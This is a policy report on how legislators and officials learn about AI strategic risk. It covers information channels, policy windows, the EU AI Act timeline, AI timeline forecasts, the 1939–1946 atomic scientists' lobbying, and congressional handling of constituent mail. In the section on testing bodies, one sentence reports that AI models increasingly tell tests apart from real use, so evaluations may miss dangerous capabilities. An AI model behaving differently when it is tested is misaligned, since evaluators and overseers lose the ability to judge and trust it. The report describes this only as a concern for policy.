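# How national decisionmakers learn about AI strategic risk in time to act, and what constituent contact with legislators contributes

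## How national officials learn about AI danger, and why timing matters

Presidents, ministers and legislators regularly make decisions about technologies they have never built or studied. Advanced AI is a difficult case because researchers disagree about its dangers. Some of those who develop it warn of AI strategic risk, meaning danger from advanced AI large enough to threaten a nation's security or human survival. They worry mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at practically all mental tasks. Other researchers think such dangers are unlikely or distant. An official who must choose between these views relies on other people for almost all the relevant facts.

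The officials who make national decisions differ by country. In the United States, Congress writes federal law, and its committee chairs largely control which bills get a hearing or a vote. The president signs or vetoes what Congress passes and can direct federal agencies by executive order. In Britain, ministers run the departments and introduce most of the bills that become law, while other members of Parliament question them and hold inquiries. The European Commission drafts European Union law, which the member governments and the elected European Parliament amend and adopt.

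All of these people rely on staff. A staffer gathers information, drafts bills and advises on votes for a legislator or a committee. Civil servants and political advisers do similar work for a minister. A member of Congress may vote on farm subsidies, fighter jets and hospital payments in one week, and the staffer who handles AI usually handles several other subjects too.

### Who controls what officials hear

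Staff and committee research can lean toward AI's benefits, even though it looks like the most neutral channel because staffers choose their own reading. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched all 50 American states for committees that a legislature or governor had asked to study AI. They found committees in 31 states and published reports from 18. The committees called for balance, but they covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks across economic sectors, and discussed the risks only briefly and in general terms. This may be partly because state governments hope to use AI and attract investment as well as regulate. It is unknown whether federal staffers lean the same way.

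The chair picks the subject, the date and most of the witnesses for a hearing. Testimony is public, which gives it weight but also makes witnesses careful. Chairs like to invite famous people, who in AI often run AI companies.

Companies speak more freely in briefings, the usually private meetings at which someone informs an official or staffer about an issue. The gap in knowledge between company and official is widest here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, points out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but leave much of this unpublished. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A company can therefore mislead an official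 by leaving out information, even if everything it says is true.

Two historical cases give some reason for concern. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe how tobacco companies drowned out independent research on smoking when governments were weighing regulation, and how energy companies held internal projections of climate damage. They add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency and published safety plans.

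Governments set up testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, partly to escape this dependence, but they have not fully escaped it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) records that some developers promised British officials "early or priority access" to models for safety research. Those promises were voluntary, so the companies still controlled what testers saw and when, and testers had a reason to stay on good terms with them to keep their access. Tests could also miss a dangerous capability because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

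Advocates, whether they work for a safety charity or an industry association, choose evidence that supports the specific action they want from the official. But their bias is easy to see, and they often bring draft text for a bill, which researchers do not. Insiders can supply facts that a company's briefers omit. But an insider usually knows only one part of one company, may hold a grudge, and may be unable to show documents without breaking a contract. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers partly for this reason. One insider's warning set off a political response in Washington in the autumn of 2026.

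Editors and reporters favour events over forecasts. The press covered computer security heavily in 1988, after a graduate student's program spread out of control across the early internet, although researchers had described the weaknesses years before. News coverage alerts officials to a danger very effectively once something has gone wrong.

That leaves constituents, the people who live in the area a legislator represents. Each controls their own message, though an advocacy group may have supplied the words. The legislator's office sorts and counts the messages before the legislator sees any. A letter mostly shows how much the sender cares. It provides little independent evidence about AI, and the people who write are seldom typical of voters.

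Governments also ask the public directly for its views. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three official calls for comment on AI. Australia's industry department received 510 submissions over two months in 2023. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration received 326 in about five weeks in early 2024. Colombia's science ministry received 73 in just over a week.

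The mix of respondents varied widely between countries. Individuals made up 74% of the American respondents and 36% of those whose submissions Australia published, while in Colombia academics made up more than half. The American agency asked the public nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombian officials issued their final plan six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content.

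Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments acknowledged the comments but none was responsive to them. This seems too harsh on Australia, whose officials published a reply linking public concerns to particular measures and then set up a temporary expert group. The finding is also about agencies, and a legislator who wants the writer's vote has a motive to listen that an agency lacks. Applying the finding to constituents' letters would therefore require separate evidence.

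### Windows, entrenchment and missing evidence

Good information can still reach officials when they are unable to act on it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why some subjects get serious attention in Washington while equally important ones do not. Over several years, he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy, and he concluded that three things develop largely separately: officials come to see a condition as a problem; specialists work out proposals, often without a particular problem in mind; and politics shifts through elections and changes in public mood and personnel.

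A policy window is a limited period in which an issue has attention and a decision on it is possible. It opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics coincide. It closes when attention moves on, when officials feel they have done something, or when nobody has a workable proposal available. In Kingdon's account, successful advocates often keep a proposal ready for years while they wait for a window to open.

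The British scholar David Collingridge had described a different difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

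Internet security fits the pattern well. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year and proposed ways to improve security. The network then served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and the chance to rebuild the network's foundations passed as commercial providers and millions of users joined.

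Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI differs in some helpful ways, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, but this is of limited help if the harm itself would be irreversible.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the "evidence dilemma", a more recent idea that is specific to AI. Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm.

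The problem Collingridge described at least becomes clearer with time. According to Bengio and colleagues in the second edition, waiting helps less with AI, because the best systems improve from month to month while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Some of the missing evidence does not exist, because scientists cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and no statute can change that. Companies hold other evidence in their files, and a law could require them to disclose it. An official who hears that "we need more evidence" should ask which kind is missing.

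One drawback of acting early is that the technology can change after rules are written. Several governments wrote rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power while the model works on an answer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make such thresholds less effective.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that demanding "enough" evidence can stop governments from taking action they need to take. The paper cites ozone and climate research, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions prompted people to look for it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. That comparison somewhat overstates how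 well AI harms can be forecast, because AI researchers have no theory comparable to the one that let nuclear physicists calculate the energy fission releases. Bommasani and colleagues themselves note that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are.

### From informed to acting

Saying that a government "knew" about a danger is too vague. An official is *informed* if they can correctly state the warning and the main reasons for it. They are *convinced* if they think the danger is likely or grave enough to justify action. Politicians are convinced of many things they never act on, so giving the issue *priority* is a separate step, in which the official devotes scarce time, staff and political capital to it instead of to other causes. Finally, someone needs a *usable proposal*, meaning text that a legislature could pass or a president could sign, which stays within the government's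 legal powers and states who must do what.

These steps need not come in order, and a channel that helps with one may not help with another. A company scientist can inform a senator in an hour but cannot supply votes, and a thousand letters may raise an issue's priority without helping the senator judge whether the warning is true.

Even after an official accepts the need to act, finding a proposal they will support can take a long time. In California it took a year. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In his veto message he said he agreed that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's design. That same month he asked for the expert study that became Bommasani and colleagues' report. The report appeared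 in June 2025, with recommendations on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a law along those lines.

### One law's calendar and the forecasts for AI

The length of the whole process varies by country and subject, but the European Union's AI Act is a well-documented example. The table lists its main steps, with dates from the Council of the EU, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 13 March* (2024), the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) and BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator. The last column applies the same intervals to a bill introduced when the next US Congress convenes in January 2027.

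| Step in the EU AI Act | Date | Months after proposal (rounded) | Same interval from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its proposal | 21 April 2021 | 0 | January 2027 |
| Member governments agree their position | 6 December 2022 | 20 | September 2028 |
| European Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 26 | March 2029 |
| Negotiators reach political agreement | December 2023 | 32 | September 2029 |
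| European Parliament holds its plenary vote | 13 March 2024 | 35 | December 2029 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | April 2030 |
| Rules on general-purpose models begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 | April 2031 |
| Act applies in full | 2 August 2028 | 87 | April 2034 |

The slowness had one advantage, because a quicker law might have missed general-purpose models, the technology that now causes most concern. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by their level of risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that governments and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. OpenAI released ChatGPT only six days before the governments agreed their position. But legislators still had to amend the Act again in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028.

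An American bill moving at this pace would run out of time before it reached the equivalent of the European Parliament's first position. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so one introduced in January 2027 would expire in January 2029.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, released a forecast on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the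 new Congress has less than a year before AI may reach that second threshold.

The forecast had changed abruptly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that the same group's expected dates were only slightly earlier than before. An estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did more than any other single source to change the group's minds. METR found that Anthropic, a leading developer, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In even the most aggressive of the group's August models, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

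Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that METR reached its estimate after three months embedded inside Anthropic. So an official whom these forecasters had carefully briefed in August had out-of-date figures by mid-November, and the decisive evidence came from inside one company, through outsiders it had let in.

Lifland and colleagues published in haste and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible.

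Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a conversation published on 27 November, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The disagreement is about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power could keep making AI research more efficient, with each improvement speeding up the next, for long enough to make years of progress in months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this.

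Even a law as slow as the AI Act would apply in full about six years before Erdil's median date. But Erdil also sees a chance of around 20% that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and such a law would then come too late. A government therefore has reason to prepare now even if it doesn't accept the AI Futures Project's dates.

Congress can move faster than Europe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed the Patriot Act, a broad expansion of surveillance powers, in about six weeks. Members already considered terrorism a danger and a priority, and the Justice Department had sought some of the powers for years. How long an AI law takes after January 2027 will depend heavily on how many members arrive already informed and convinced, and on whether anyone has a bill ready.

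## Atomic scientists and the US government, 1939–1946

Atomic physicists also understood a dangerous new technology far better than the officials who had to decide what to do with it. In 1939 a few of them persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to look into atomic bombs. In 1945 another group failed to stop his successor, Harry Truman, from using the bomb on Japan without warning. Over the following year, scientists campaigned over who should control atomic energy and got much of what they wanted. Messages from voters played a part only in that last campaign.

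### The Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939

In January 1939 two German chemists published their discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had already conceived of a chain reaction that could release enormous energy, and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He did not know President Roosevelt, so he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, dated 2 August. In it Einstein told Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and speed up their experiments.

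Roosevelt did not hear of Einstein's letter for 70 days. Szilard had given it to Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US government history, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. The Library of Congress (2020) attributes it to Sachs, who held the letter until he could get a proper meeting because he feared that Roosevelt might overlook or misunderstand it. War broke out in Europe on 1 September, so both explanations are plausible.

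Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October. He delivered Einstein's letter with a memo from Szilard and his own summary, and explained the main points aloud. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the cost. Sachs returned for breakfast the next morning and convinced him. Sachs's caution about simply posting the letter looks justified, since even he, a trusted friend of Roosevelt, needed two attempts in person.

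The first official steps came quickly. On 19 October 1939, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board with the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). The board met two days later, according to The Spokesman-Review. In November it recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments. But the first grant was only $6,000 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), and in April 1940 Einstein was still writing to ask for faster work on a larger scale. The government moved from research to developing a weapon only in 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible. The Army took over the work, known as the Manhattan Project, in 1942 and eventually spent about $2 billion.

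Roosevelt was informed and at least partly convinced within a day of meeting Sachs, but the bomb did not become a priority for about two years. The Nuclear Museum calls Einstein's letter vital, while OSTI treats Roosevelt's approval of uranium research as only the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. OSTI's view seems closer to the truth, because Einstein had thought a uranium bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, and the British scientists gave officials a good reason to think otherwise.

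The letter helped start a weapon programme that Szilard spent the summer of 1945 trying to restrain. Germany never came close to building a bomb. Einstein later called signing the letter the "one great mistake" of his life, though he thought the danger from Germany partly justified it, according to Intel Today's *On This Day — Einstein Letter to FDR (October 11 1939)* (2018). Some people now worry that warnings about AI could similarly feed a race.

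### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb in the hope of preventing an arms race after the war. Churchill was angry enough to suggest confining Bohr (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). On 18 September the two leaders signed a note that rejected Bohr's idea and allowed for using the bomb against Japan.

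After Roosevelt died in April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science administrators, to advise Truman on the bomb. Its Scientific Panel had four physicists: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, briefed its staff on the committee's findings the next day. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, part of an Energy Department history. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired a group of seven that included Szilard. Eugene Rabinowitch, who later founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, did most of the writing (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

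*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust the United States just when it needed their agreement to control atomic weapons. It proposed revealing the bomb in an uninhabited place instead. If international control looked unlikely, it recommended that the government consider not revealing the bomb at all, so that other countries would have less reason to hurry to build their own. The argument rested on a technical judgement that no "secret" would last, because competent physicists elsewhere could repeat the work.

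Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was away, so he presented it to an assistant, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compton attached a cover sheet criticising the report. On 14 June, Compton took copies to the other panel members at Los Alamos, the laboratory building the bomb, according to a Stanford University chronology. The panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee stood by its advice. It is unclear how much the administration discussed Franck's arguments, according to a second history from the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

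Szilard next tried to reach Truman himself with a petition dated 17 July, which asked him not to use atomic bombs unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 68 other scientists signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Because the project was secret, the petition had to go up the chain of command. Compton forwarded it to the Army on 24 July, and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, kept it until 1 August before sending it to Stimson's office. Truman never saw it. On 25 July the Army had issued the order to use the bomb, and an American crew dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

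Both documents were late. Franck's group finished eight weeks before Hiroshima, but ten days after the Interim Committee first gave its advice. It would have been hard for them to start much sooner, since Compton's briefing prompted the report. Secrecy also left the scientists no other way to press their case. They could not speak to reporters, and almost nobody in Congress knew that the project existed.

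But an earlier warning might have failed too. Bohr reached both leaders almost a year before Hiroshima, and they understood his proposal well enough to turn it down. Truman might also have thought Szilard's petition was out of date, because the Allies published surrender terms on 26 July and Japan did not accept them. And officials did have scientific advice, from a panel of four physicists more eminent than most of the petition's signers. These physicists had worked closely with the government for years and were inclined to trust it.

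### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists could in principle take their case to the public. But the War Department asked them for "the greatest possible reserve", in Szilard's words, so they kept fairly quiet for two months, until the administration produced a bill.

War Department lawyers drafted the May-Johnson bill for the Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. It would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, and military officers could have held both posts. The commission would have controlled nearly all nuclear research and could have made any of it secret, with prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its rules and up to thirty for leaks intended to endanger the country.

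The House Military Affairs Committee, which May chaired, held a single day of hearings on 9 October. All four witnesses supported the bill: the new secretary of war, Robert Patterson; Groves; and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago at about the same time, and the scientists there met that evening to discuss it. Edward Levi, a law professor at the university, also helped them and criticised the bill's restrictions on research.

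*A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) is the standard history of what followed. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis that relies heavily on Smith's book, retells the campaign more critically. Both describe a movement of young laboratory scientists who were often at odds with their former bosses. On 11 October, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Herbert Anderson, a physicist from Los Alamos, wrote to a colleague that he believed "these worthy men were duped".

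Scientists at the different laboratories also disagreed with each other. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium for the bomb, the Army had kept scientists from discussing their work across departments, and those scientists ended the war deeply suspicious of military control. Scientists at Los Alamos had been able to talk freely among themselves, and they were more willing to believe Oppenheimer when he said public opposition would do harm. It took them most of October to change their minds.

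By 15 October several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel. Largely because of their protests, the House held a second day of hearings, at which Szilard and Anderson testified. By the end of the month the four main project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to Garisto, who wrote a short history for the American Physical Society. On 31 October scientists from all the major laboratories met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Of 23 delegates at its office in November, only six were 35 or older. TIME's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* describes a nearly penniless lobby in a fifth-floor attic and reports that nine-tenths of its members had never voted.

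The scientists also got other people to write. On 23 October, 60 scientists, educators and civic leaders sent Congress a joint telegram against the bill, and on 5 November 50 scientists in San Diego wrote to their congressmen. Supporters of the bill replied with an open letter from 200 people in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer. Drueding reports that letters "poured in" from all over the country but gives no total. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported at the time that scientists' protests had flooded the House committee and that the committee had begun to rewrite the bill.

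The committee softened the secrecy rules in the week of 22 October, but this did not satisfy the bill's opponents. Truman's administration began to back away in early November and had dropped the bill by the end of the month, less than two months after he had asked Congress to hurry. By December the bill had so little support in the Senate that nobody brought it up.

### From McMahon's bill to the Atomic Energy Act

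Stopping a bill is usually easier than passing one, and the scientists still needed a law they could accept. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. The committee gave the scientists a policy window and a sponsor. It had eleven members, including Johnson, and met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

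The scientists gave members of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy a basic course in atomic science, which Drueding calls "physics for senators". The committee's scientific adviser, the physicist Edward Condon, was also one of the leaders of the scientists' movement. Attendance at the hearings was uneven. When the Los Alamos physicist Philip Morrison testified on 6 December, the committee's transcript (1945) lists six of the eleven senators as present.

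Outside Congress, the scientists worked through organisations that already had large memberships. They set up the National Committee on Atomic Information, which supplied speakers and plain-language material. *National Committee on Atomic Information Records* (Kerwin, 2012) lists among the committee's partners the two main trade union federations, the Federal Council of Churches and the League of Women Voters. A few hundred physicists could not have produced much mail by themselves, but these groups had members all over the country.

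McMahon introduced his bill on 20 December. The scientists had helped to shape it, and it met all of their main objections to May–Johnson. At the hearings in January, the Federation's witness told senators that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported the bill. Truman endorsed civilian control in a letter dated 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946) and praised the hearings for giving the public a clearer understanding of the subject.

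On 16 February, news broke of a spy ring in Canada that had passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Almost immediately, Congress was receiving very few letters in support of the bill. Groves complained publicly of "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". On 12 March, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could examine every matter before the new commission.

The scientists' groups protested, and Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, also negotiated. He went to Washington on 19 March and soon met General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, who favoured limiting the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment so that the board would deal only with military applications. Some of Hogness's colleagues thought he could have won more.

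In April senators tightened the bill's secrecy rules. The Federation's leaders disliked the changes but decided to back the bill and get it through quickly. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 1 June. The House added 71 amendments and passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. A joint committee then had to reconcile the two versions. As soon as the scientists' groups knew who its members were, they organised telegrams, visits and phone calls to them. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946, almost ten months after May and Johnson introduced their bill.

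The table, based mainly on Drueding, compares the bill the scientists opposed, the one they backed and the final law.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Final act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs atomic energy | Part-time commission; officers may hold the top two posts | Full-time civilian commission | Full-time civilian commission |
| Formal role for the military | No set role, but no limit either | None | Liaison board for military applications |
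| Scientific information | Commission may keep anything secret | Commission controls release but must also spread information | Secret unless the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty for leaks | 30 years in prison | No more than under the existing Espionage Act | Death |
| Later international agreements | Not mentioned | Override the law | Remain possible |

The scientists got civilian control but lost on secrecy. The final act included the death penalty, which made it harsher in one respect than the bill they had fought. It also stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Parts of the act disappointed the movement's leaders, but they considered it a success overall.

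### How much credit the scientists deserve

Most accounts give the scientists a large share of the credit, at least for defeating the May–Johnson bill. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that the scientists' movement in particular pushed the objection to military power. Garisto cites the historian Donald Strickland, who in 1968 called the campaign the first large confrontation between scientists and politicians in American history. The timing also supports the claim, because the president, the Army and the best-known physicists backed the bill in early October, but it lost momentum within weeks of the scientists' arrival in Washington.

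One reason for caution is that Smith was close to the people she wrote about. According to the Nuclear Museum, she had lived at Los Alamos during the war, was friendly with Oppenheimer and later worked as an assistant editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Drueding complains that Smith's book is too uncritical but takes most of her own facts from it, so the two accounts are not independent. Another reason is that powerful people in government had objections too. Truman's budget officials disliked May–Johnson because it gave the president too little control over the commission, and many senators did not want a House committee to settle such a large question in a day.

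It is even harder to say what the letters and telegrams achieved. They arrived in the same weeks as the visits, the hearings and the press coverage, so nobody can isolate their effect. Mail fell after the spy news and the bill became stricter soon afterwards, but the news also alarmed senators directly, and they might have tightened the bill whatever their constituents wrote. Members of Congress did at least remember the messages. During another fight over atomic policy in 1949, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter quoted a press report that members found the new telegrams much like those they had received over the 1946 law.

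The teaching also had mixed results. According to TIME's *All Over Again*, after five months of hearings the senators agreed only that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb. The scientists had told them repeatedly that there was no secret to keep. They had persuaded many senators that civilians should be in charge, but had not convinced them of this technical claim, which was behind much of their case.

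That claim mattered most for international control, which the scientists cared about more than any domestic law. Here they had no bill to oppose or committee to lobby, and American voters could not put pressure on the Soviet government. Talks at the United Nations had deadlocked by spring 1948. Franck and colleagues had written in 1945 that Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

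## What happens to a constituent's letter in a congressional office

The telegrams about atomic energy in 1946 went to congressional offices with small staffs and no computers. Americans now send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, according to *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck's written testimony for a December 2025 House subcommittee hearing. That total includes tour requests and requests for help with federal agencies as well as opinions on bills. It averages about 2,900 a week for each of the 535 members, and some senators receive more than 25,000 a week.

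A House member can employ up to 18 full-time staffers and a senator usually has 35 to 60, some in Washington and some in their home district or state. Members receive more messages than they could read, so interns and junior staffers read most of them and record most of what they read as a line in a database.

### From arrival to mail report

Most people who contact Congress do it online. Advocacy groups' mass emails reach House offices through a separate system, Communicating with Congress, which saves staff some sorting but makes form messages easy to set aside. Paper letters take longer because Congress has screened its mail offsite since the anthrax attacks of 2001. Interns and staff assistants answer the phones and listen to voicemail.

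Staff first check that the sender lives in the district or state, usually from the home address. Many offices screen out letters from everyone else. This limits people worried about AI, because most of them live outside the districts of the committee chairs who control AI bills.

Staff then log the message by subject and position. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which summarises a survey of staff in 26 offices, gives "Pro/Con H.R. X" as a typical entry (H.R. is the prefix for a House bill). The entry often omits the sender's reasons because the databases are slow and have little room for them.

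A legislative correspondent, the staffer who handles replies, then looks for an approved letter on the subject. If there isn't one, the correspondent drafts one, and the legislative director or chief of staff almost always has to approve it. In one survey, members helped approve new replies in 42% of offices. An unfamiliar question can get more senior attention than a familiar one because someone has to decide what the member thinks.

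Finally, staff in about nine offices out of ten compile a mail report, an internal summary of how many people made contact and about what. Two-thirds of offices do this weekly. A 2015 study found that 78% of offices sent the report to the chief of staff but only 50% sent it to the member. About half listed only the top issues, often three or five, and only a quarter included any of the constituents' own words.

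A member may still see a particular letter, because staffers pass along ones they find moving or unusual. Senior staff also search the database before a vote. When Republicans tried to repeal President Obama's health care law in 2017, one chief of staff had the messages sorted into those from people who wanted to keep the law, people who thought the repeal bill did not go far enough, and people who supported the bill. The staff concluded that most constituents who had contacted the office opposed the bill.

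Meetings bypass most of this. A scheduler books the meeting, and the constituent usually gets 15 to 30 minutes with a legislative assistant, the staffer who researches a policy area and advises the member on it. The assistant can ask the constituent questions, which isn't possible with a tally. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports that members hold such meetings too, often with four to eight constituent groups a day when Congress is in session.

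Offices handle calls much like emails, but calls can overwhelm an office within hours. In early 2025, after the new Trump administration began cutting federal programmes, senators counted 1,600 calls a minute, compared with the usual 40, according to CBS News' *Constituents are flooding New York federal lawmakers' phone lines*. Calls to Representative Tom Suozzi of New York rose from 25 a day to more than 250. Suozzi said he received the count every day and that the top two subjects were Elon Musk and a freeze on federal funding. A dozen calls about AI in the same week would have been easy to miss. Leah Greenberg of Indivisible, a progressive campaign group, told CBS that people who care about several issues should make a separate call for each if they want staff to log them.

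### What staff say about influence

Congressional staff estimate that at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form messages, and the true share may be as high as 90%. They also say that form messages count for much less than personalised ones. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has surveyed staff on this since 2004. In 2015 it asked roughly 190 staff what would influence a member who had not yet reached a firm decision. Fitch and colleagues report that 94% said constituent visits would have some or a lot of influence, compared with 92% for individual emails, 88% for individual letters, 84% for phone calls and 56% for form emails.

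Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* reproduces the foundation's most quoted finding: 70% of staff said that fewer than 50 personalised emails would get their office's attention, while 16% said that fewer than 50 form emails would make it consider the request. Staff said only that the office would pay attention or consider the request, which is a much lower bar than acting on it. Advocates sometimes overlook this difference and cite the figures as evidence that 50 good letters will get an undecided member to act.

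These surveys are weak evidence. Staff have a motive to tell the public that its letters matter. It is easy to agree that something has "some influence", and 83% of the same staff said so of a visit from a lobbyist. The question excludes members who have already made up their minds, which on a partisan issue is nearly all of them. One funder of the 2017 report was a membership group for associations, which run many of these letter campaigns.

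LegBranch reached almost the opposite conclusion, that calls, emails and letters rarely influence policy. The junior staffers it surveyed described most messages as misinformed, badly timed or unrelated to what the member was working on. This finding also relies on what staff say, and they came from only 26 offices. The two surveys may disagree partly because the foundation mostly asks senior staff, who see the letters that others have picked out, while LegBranch also heard from the people who log all of them.

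*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) offers slightly better evidence, from an experiment within a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff. Fewer than one in ten of those invited responded, 101 people from 91 offices. Respondents were asked to imagine that letters had arrived about a bill, and the experiment randomly varied the number of letters, how alike they were and who had sent them.

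On a four-point scale, staff were 0.92 points more likely to tell the member about letters when there were 20 than when there were two. Going from 20 letters to 200 added only another 0.44 points, and had no detectable effect on how much weight the letters would carry in the staffer's advice. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the first 20 letters. Similar wording, as when constituents copy and paste, cut both measures by almost half a point. The letters were hypothetical, and only field experiments can show whether real ones change votes.

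### Two letters about AI

Fitch and colleagues also report what staff would like to find in a message and how often they find it.

| Content of the message | Staff who find it helpful | Staff who see it frequently |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the bill on the district or state | 91% | 9% |
| Reasons for supporting or opposing the bill | 90% | 50% |
| A specific ask | 88% | 59% |
| A personal story about the issue | 79% | 18% |

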